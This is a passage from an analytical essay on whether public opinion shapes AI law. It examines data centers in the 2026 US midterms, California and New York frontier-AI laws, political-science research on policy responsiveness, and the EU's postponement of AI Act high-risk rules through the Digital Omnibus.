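The most favorable evidence comes from exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most people who opposed having one in their community voted Democratic. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, in a Hart Research survey for the campaign group Climate Power.

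But Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The polls asked different questions, which explains the apparent contradiction.

| Survey | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | The country's biggest issue | 1% chose AI |
| Pew Research Center, July | The one issue they wanted candidates to discuss | Fewer than 4% named AI |
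| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| CBS News, exit poll | How much data centers mattered to their vote | A major factor for over half |

Both post-election results may be right, because a voter can have many major factors but only one main reason. The questions also covered different things. Someone who is angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may choose "cost of living" from a list rather than "AI". Campaigns encouraged voters to connect data centers with the cost of living, since opposition to data centers often blended with the Democrats' message on affordability, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Cygnal's 1% therefore probably understates the role of data centers.

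The exit polls, however, show much less than they seem to. Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In an August survey by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Suppose that 40% of voters are Democrats, 40% are Republicans, and the other 20% are independents who split evenly. If everyone votes by party as usual, the opponents make up this share of the electorate:

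0.4 × 76 + 0.2 × 67 + 0.4 × 52 = 64.6%

Those who are opponents and also vote Democratic make up:

0.4 × 76 + 0.1 × 67 = 37.1%

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 57%, so a clear majority of data-center opponents would vote Democratic in an evenly divided election even if data centers had no effect. To show that the issue won votes, a survey would have to find people who changed their vote because of it, or a larger swing in places with planned data centers than in similar places without them.

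CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area but still mostly voted Republican. The Massachusetts researchers suggest only that Republicans' links to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their defeat. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who most strongly supported data-center development were the most likely to lose. If those lawmakers were mostly Republicans, many would have lost in any Democratic wave.

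Other explanations for the result are better supported. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory mainly to economic discontent. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, reports that about 4 in 10 considered the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy. With a sample that large, chance can't explain the ranking. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that the winning coalition was united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

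The issue of data centers probably helped some Democrats in close races, mostly as an example of rising costs. Little evidence suggests that voters were choosing between policies on frontier models. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that people felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future.

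Local ballots are much better evidence of what people wanted, because voters decided on data centers directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 that would have helped construction, Mills reports. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Most of these places presumably voted because of an existing dispute, so they aren't typical of the country, but the result is still lopsided.

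### What have the winners proposed?

ABC News reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on them by over three to one. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, the Democrat elected governor of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him over it.

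In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction of AI data centers. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy and technology, has also supported a moratorium. Edwards describes two narrower bills. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause, and the bipartisan GRID Act would keep new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts off the grid.

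These proposals mostly concern electricity, water and land. A national construction ban would slow frontier AI by limiting the supply of computing power. Paying for power lines would not make a model safer, and a company that complied with the GRID Savings Act could still release an untested model.

Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto whatever Democrats pass. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if all vote, so a federal law on frontier models would need either his consent or many Republicans voting against him. Democrats have more power to stop Congress from preempting state AI laws, since they will decide which bills reach a vote. The election's first effect on frontier AI may be that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act survive.

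### Do state laws reflect voters or experts?

States have acted where Congress hasn't, and one can read this as democracy working at the level where it still can. Voters in both parties want more regulation. California and New York have no filibuster, and Democrats control both legislatures, so a popular bill faces fewer obstacles there than in Congress. State legislators have also passed laws on matters that plainly worry their constituents. In October 2025, for example, Newsom signed rules for companion chatbots that include protections for children. The successful resistance to preemption suggests that voters, or at least their governors, value the freedom to make such laws.

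The frontier laws look more like the work of specialists than a response to public opinion. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit concerned with human extinction, and Encode Justice, a youth group focused on AI. Encode also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from Biden's executive order, and the idea of published safety plans came largely from documents AI companies had already written voluntarily. Academics convened by Newsom then decided which of these ideas to endorse.

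SB 53's contents also match these groups' priorities better than the public's. It deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not with layoffs or electricity bills. Many Americans tell pollsters they fear AI could threaten human survival, so they share some of the law's concerns, but no poll shows them asking for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal models.

The history of the bills suggests that public demand led governors to sign a law, while experts and companies shaped what the laws require. New York's fines fell by 90% during six months in which demand for regulation was not falling, which is hard to explain if public demand determined the details. But if only experts and companies had mattered, Newsom could have dropped the subject after his veto. Instead he commissioned a report and signed a weaker law, which allowed him to tell worried voters that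 California had acted and AI companies that it hadn't gone too far.

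## How far does public opinion move AI law?

Political scientists have studied the link between public opinion and policy for decades, mostly on older subjects such as defense spending and welfare. Their work suggests when AI law is likely to follow public opinion, and it affects how some of the polls should be interpreted.

### What does a request for "more regulation" measure?

Christopher Wlezien, an American political scientist, found in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that when the US government spent more on defense, fewer Americans asked it to spend still more. A thermostat works in much the same way, turning the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off once it is warm. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka tested the idea in Britain and Canada as well. Their model is short:

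R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy people prefer, and P is the level they already have. When pollsters ask whether the government should do more or less, they are measuring R, the difference between the two.

Suppose that Americans and Germans want AI law to be equally strict. On an invented scale, the average preference in both countries is 50, and individual preferences form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10. American law is at 42, while German law, which includes the AI Act, is at 50. People ask for more regulation if they want the law to be at least 4 points stricter, and for less if they want it at least 4 points looser. The 66% of Americans whose preference is 46 or higher therefore ask for more.

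| | Preferred level (P*) | Actual law (P) | Average demand (R) | Want more (%) | Content (%) | Want less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 42 | 8 | 66 | 23 | 12 |
| Germany | 50 | 50 | 0 | 34 | 31 | 34 |

The two publics in the example have identical preferences, yet the American row matches Navigator Research's October 2026 survey. American demand for more regulation is therefore not evidence of a cultural difference from Europe.

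Similar survey answers aren't evidence that Americans and Europeans share the same culture. To compare how much regulation people ultimately want, a survey has to measure that separately from whether they want new rules. Lundgren and Tallberg came close when they asked how far AI requires regulation, and Americans and Germans gave almost the same average answer. But some respondents may still have been thinking about whether their own country needed new rules.

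The model also implies that public demand for regulation should fall once the law becomes stricter. Soroka and Wlezien found this mainly on subjects that people follow, and less where several levels of government share responsibility, because people then find it harder to tell what the policy is. Most people don't follow AI regulation closely, and several levels of government share responsibility for it. Changes in AI law are also harder to follow than changes in a budget, because no single number measures how strict a law is.

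American demand for AI regulation has risen rather than cooled since California's SB 53 took effect. Most Americans live outside California, and probably few have heard of the law. The level of regulation they prefer may also have risen as AI became more capable and the news more alarming. In the model, demand for more regulation (R) increases just as much when the preferred level (P*) goes up as when the actual level (P) goes down, so demand can grow even if a government repeals nothing.

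### When do companies get their way?

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because few voters followed the subject. Politicians therefore had little to gain from mastering it and relied on the managers' expertise. Culpepper called this "quiet politics". Executive pay was different, because public anger gave politicians a reason to oppose business.

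On this view, American companies should do better on rules for frontier models than on data centers, and they have. New York weakened the RAISE Act in negotiations that few voters are likely to have followed, while opponents of data centers won nearly all the local ballots in November 2026. But the theory is only useful if researchers measure salience independently of the outcome, as Culpepper did by counting newspaper articles. Otherwise they could explain any victory for business by saying that few voters were paying attention.

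Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached the bleaker conclusion, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), that middle-income Americans had little or no independent influence on federal policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and among those richer than 90% of the population, compared how many powerful interest groups were for and against, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. When they considered all three influences together, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the richer group, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for the middle-income group, which was indistinguishable from zero.

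Critics objected that the method can't easily separate the influence of two groups who mostly agree, and the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans had a correlation of 0.78. Omar Bashir showed in 2015, using simulated data, that the method could miss real influence by average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked only at the 185 proposals on which the two groups' majorities disagreed. The affluent won 53% of the time, which is hard to tell from an even split because the margin of error is about 7 points.

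Gilens replies that average citizens who win only when the rich agree with them are lucky rather than powerful. That is a fair point, but the data don't show that their victories are mere luck. The finding that American government is slow to change policy is more dependable. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it within four years only 43% of the time. A two-thirds majority for more AI regulation could therefore easily fail to produce a federal law, regardless of what the rich think.

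### Do EU governments follow their voters?

Sara Hagemann, Sara Hobolt and Christopher Wratil examined this in *Government Responsiveness in the European Union* (2017), using national governments' votes in the Council on EU laws since 1999. Governments were more likely to vote against proposals that extended the EU's authority when their voters were skeptical of the EU. The effect was stronger where European integration was a prominent issue in national party politics, which fits Culpepper's view of salience.

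However, a vote against a proposal doesn't necessarily change it. Most Council votes are nearly unanimous, so a government may oppose a law it expects to pass, mainly to show voters at home that it tried. An earlier study, Dimiter Toshkov's *Public Opinion and Policy Output in the European Union* (2011), found that public support for the EU predicted the number of important directives the EU produced until the mid-1990s, but not afterwards.

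Both studies are about how much power people want the EU to have. A German who is content with the EU's powers may still think its AI law is too strict or too lenient, and neither study can show whether that opinion affects the law. The best available test of whether public opinion affects AI law is what the EU did when it reopened the AI Act.

### Why did the EU postpone part of the AI Act?

In 2025, majorities in seven EU countries told YouGov that regulating AI effectively mattered more than letting it develop freely. A year later, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as hiring or as safety components of regulated products.

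Sources give different dates for the law's adoption. The European Parliament's research service gives May 29, 2026, which may be a mistake for June 29. According to the EU's Official Journal, which published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament approved the text on June 16, and the Council's approval on June 29 completed its adoption. The law is dated July 8, the day it was signed. It appeared in the journal on July 24 and took effect three days later.

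The most practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards organizations for them in 2023, and the organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

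Political pressure for a delay started before the second deadline passed. In June 2025, Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). In July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Mistral, ASML and Mercedes-Benz called for a two-year pause (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). The pause they wanted would cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (Kroet, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, 2025).

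Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, made a narrower request in September. He wanted to pause the AI Act's high-risk stage until officials better understood its drawbacks. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reports that he called the Act "a source of uncertainty". His 2024 report on European competitiveness had already argued that excessive regulation was holding companies back. But he thought the first rules had gone smoothly, and that the code of practice for general-purpose models had helped clarify companies' responsibilities.

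The American government was pushing in the same direction. Vice President JD Vance criticized "excessive" European regulation in February 2025, and President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission's November proposal followed pushback from large technology companies.

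We can't say exactly how much each of these influences mattered, because they all favored the same outcome within a few months. But the demands of European manufacturers and employers, and the missing standards, seem to have mattered more than American pressure. The delay to the high-risk rules helps many of those manufacturers and employers. If American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have made its largest concession on general-purpose models, most of which come from American companies, but it left those rules almost untouched.

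### What did Parliament and the Council change?

In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission called its changes "technical in nature" and decided that they didn't need an impact assessment. It consulted widely but quickly, with a main call for evidence that lasted four weeks and drew 513 responses. Several business representatives wanted later deadlines, while citizens and campaign groups disputed the need for them, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Smaller companies mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

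Parliament and the Council then altered the proposal in ways that pleased different groups:

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring | Rules apply six months after standards or similar tools are ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | Rules apply from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply a year after the tools are ready, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | Rules apply from August 2, 2028 |
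| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it; companies lose their general duty | Companies must support it but needn't guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Systems in high-risk areas that a company judges harmless | No registration | Simplified registration |
| Apps that make nude images of people without consent | No new ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The industry group CCIA Europe had asked for exactly those fixed dates. Campaigners and data-protection authorities wanted to keep registration and largely succeeded. Organized groups on both sides therefore had some influence, though business gained more on the timetable. The new date for the hiring rules is 16 months later than the original.

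The ban on "nudifier" apps followed a public outcry. In January 2026, after the Commission had made its proposal, X users had Elon Musk's chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs. The ban covers AI systems intended to make such images of identifiable people, or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The harm was easy to understand, and hardly any politician would want to defend the apps, whereas few people followed the argument over technical standards. As Culpepper's theory would suggest, the same law tightened the rules on the subject that had drawn public attention while delaying those on the more obscure one.

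The executives asked for a pause, but frontier developers' duties remained in force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and similar responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For a company like OpenAI, which makes both a model and a chatbot that runs on it, European supervision became more centralized but no lighter.

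### Did the Omnibus defy the public?

Some observers think the EU's AI omnibus changed too little to defy public opinion. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU gained time without fixing an overly demanding law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause. Even DIGITALEUROPE, an industry group that supported the delay, considered the proposal's other amendments modest in its *AI omnibus* (2026).

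Others see a victory for lobbyists. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected the claim that the changes were merely technical and called the procedure highly questionable on democratic grounds. Verdict (2025) cites campaigners' estimate that large technology companies spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, and argues that the delay looks more like regulatory capture than routine administration. The sum indicates how much access the companies could buy, but not whether they needed it to succeed.

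Some survey evidence supports the charge that governments are defying the public. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in six countries, including Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States. Respondents generally opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. They also wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems. The EU instead postponed its rules for high-risk systems and kept those for general-purpose models.

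But the survey took place before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and many respondents were ambivalent about regulation. Neither AlgoSoc nor YouGov asked about a delay. Someone who wants effective regulation might support a delay until there are usable standards, or oppose one because they think companies have already had long enough. To ask fairly, a pollster would explain that the standards are late and then ask whether the rules should apply on time anyway.

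It is too strong, then, to say that the EU defied its citizens, because nobody had asked them about the choice it made, but there is little sign that it followed them either. The European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its members evidently saw little danger in voting for it. Parliament presented the law as a way of helping companies while keeping the AI Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. Public support for regulation may have discouraged politicians from going further, for example by repealing the high-risk rules, but the lack of a proposal to repeal them is hard to count as evidence that it did.

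### Do leaders and the news shape attitudes?

Public opinion may affect law, but politicians can also change public opinion. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters seldom switched to a politician because of their own views on a policy. More often, they adopted the views of a politician they already supported.

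Democrats and Republicans switched positions on trusting the government to regulate AI after Donald Trump became president again, which fits this pattern. But the switch doesn't show that politicians taught people to fear AI, and party politics can't easily explain the jump in worry in 2023.

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects, such as immigration or climate, in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, the stories increased discussion of the subject on Twitter by about 63% of a normal day's volume. Even small outlets can therefore make an issue more prominent. Twitter users aren't typical of the public, though, and people who talk more about AI may not worry more about it.

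### Does the AI Act reassure Europeans?

A law could make people less worried about AI. It could also satisfy their demand for regulation even if they still think AI is just as dangerous. The thermostatic model concerns the second effect, so a fall in demand for new rules wouldn't prove that the AI Act had reassured anyone.

There seems to be no direct test of whether the Act has made Europeans less worried, but research on an older law gives reason to doubt it. In *A Public Transformed?* (2007), Joe Soss and Sanford Schram examined the 1996 American welfare reform, which some Democrats hoped would make voters more sympathetic to poor people. They found little change in public attitudes and argued that a policy affects mass opinion less when most people see it only from a distance. The AI Act is distant in this sense because mainly companies and officials deal with it directly. Most of the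 high-risk rules, which people might notice when seeking a job or a loan, don't apply yet.

Comparing countries gives no clear answer either. Italians are much more worried about AI than Germans, and the AI Act can't explain that difference because it covers both countries. In YouGov's nine-country survey, the five countries covered by the Act were less negative about AI than the four outside it. But those four are also the only English-speaking countries in the survey, so it can't be used to separate the effect of the law from the effect of English-language news.

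Countries that YouGov left out could help to separate them:

| Main language | AI Act applies | AI Act doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| English | Ireland | United Kingdom |
| German | Austria | German-speaking Switzerland |

If the law reassures people, the Irish should be calmer than the British, and Austrians calmer than the German-speaking Swiss. If English-language news is the main cause of worry, the Irish should resemble the British instead. A single survey still wouldn't be enough, because the Irish and the British differ in other ways. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the rules take effect, and compare the changes:

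effect of the law = change in Ireland − change in the United Kingdom

If the share of worried people rose by 2 points in Ireland and 6 in the United Kingdom, the estimated effect of the Act would be −4 points. This assumes that the two shares would have moved together without the Act, which the researchers could check by collecting data from several years before it. The estimate might also understate the effect, because British companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the Act, and some will probably treat their British customers the same way.

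An experiment could test whether knowing about the AI Act changes people's attitudes. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a short, accurate description of the Act, the same description with news of the postponement, or a text about an unrelated EU law. Everyone would then say how worried they are about AI, how strict they think current law is (perceived P), how strict it should be (P*), and whether they want more regulation (R). Measuring these separately would show whether the law reassures people or only satisfies their demand for one.

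The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the share who are worried, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a 5-point difference when 35% are worried, each group needs about 1,430 people, or roughly 4,300 per country for the three groups. A large research project could afford that. The experiment could begin at any time, but the before-and-after comparison has to start before December 2, 2027, when the rules on hiring and credit are due to apply.
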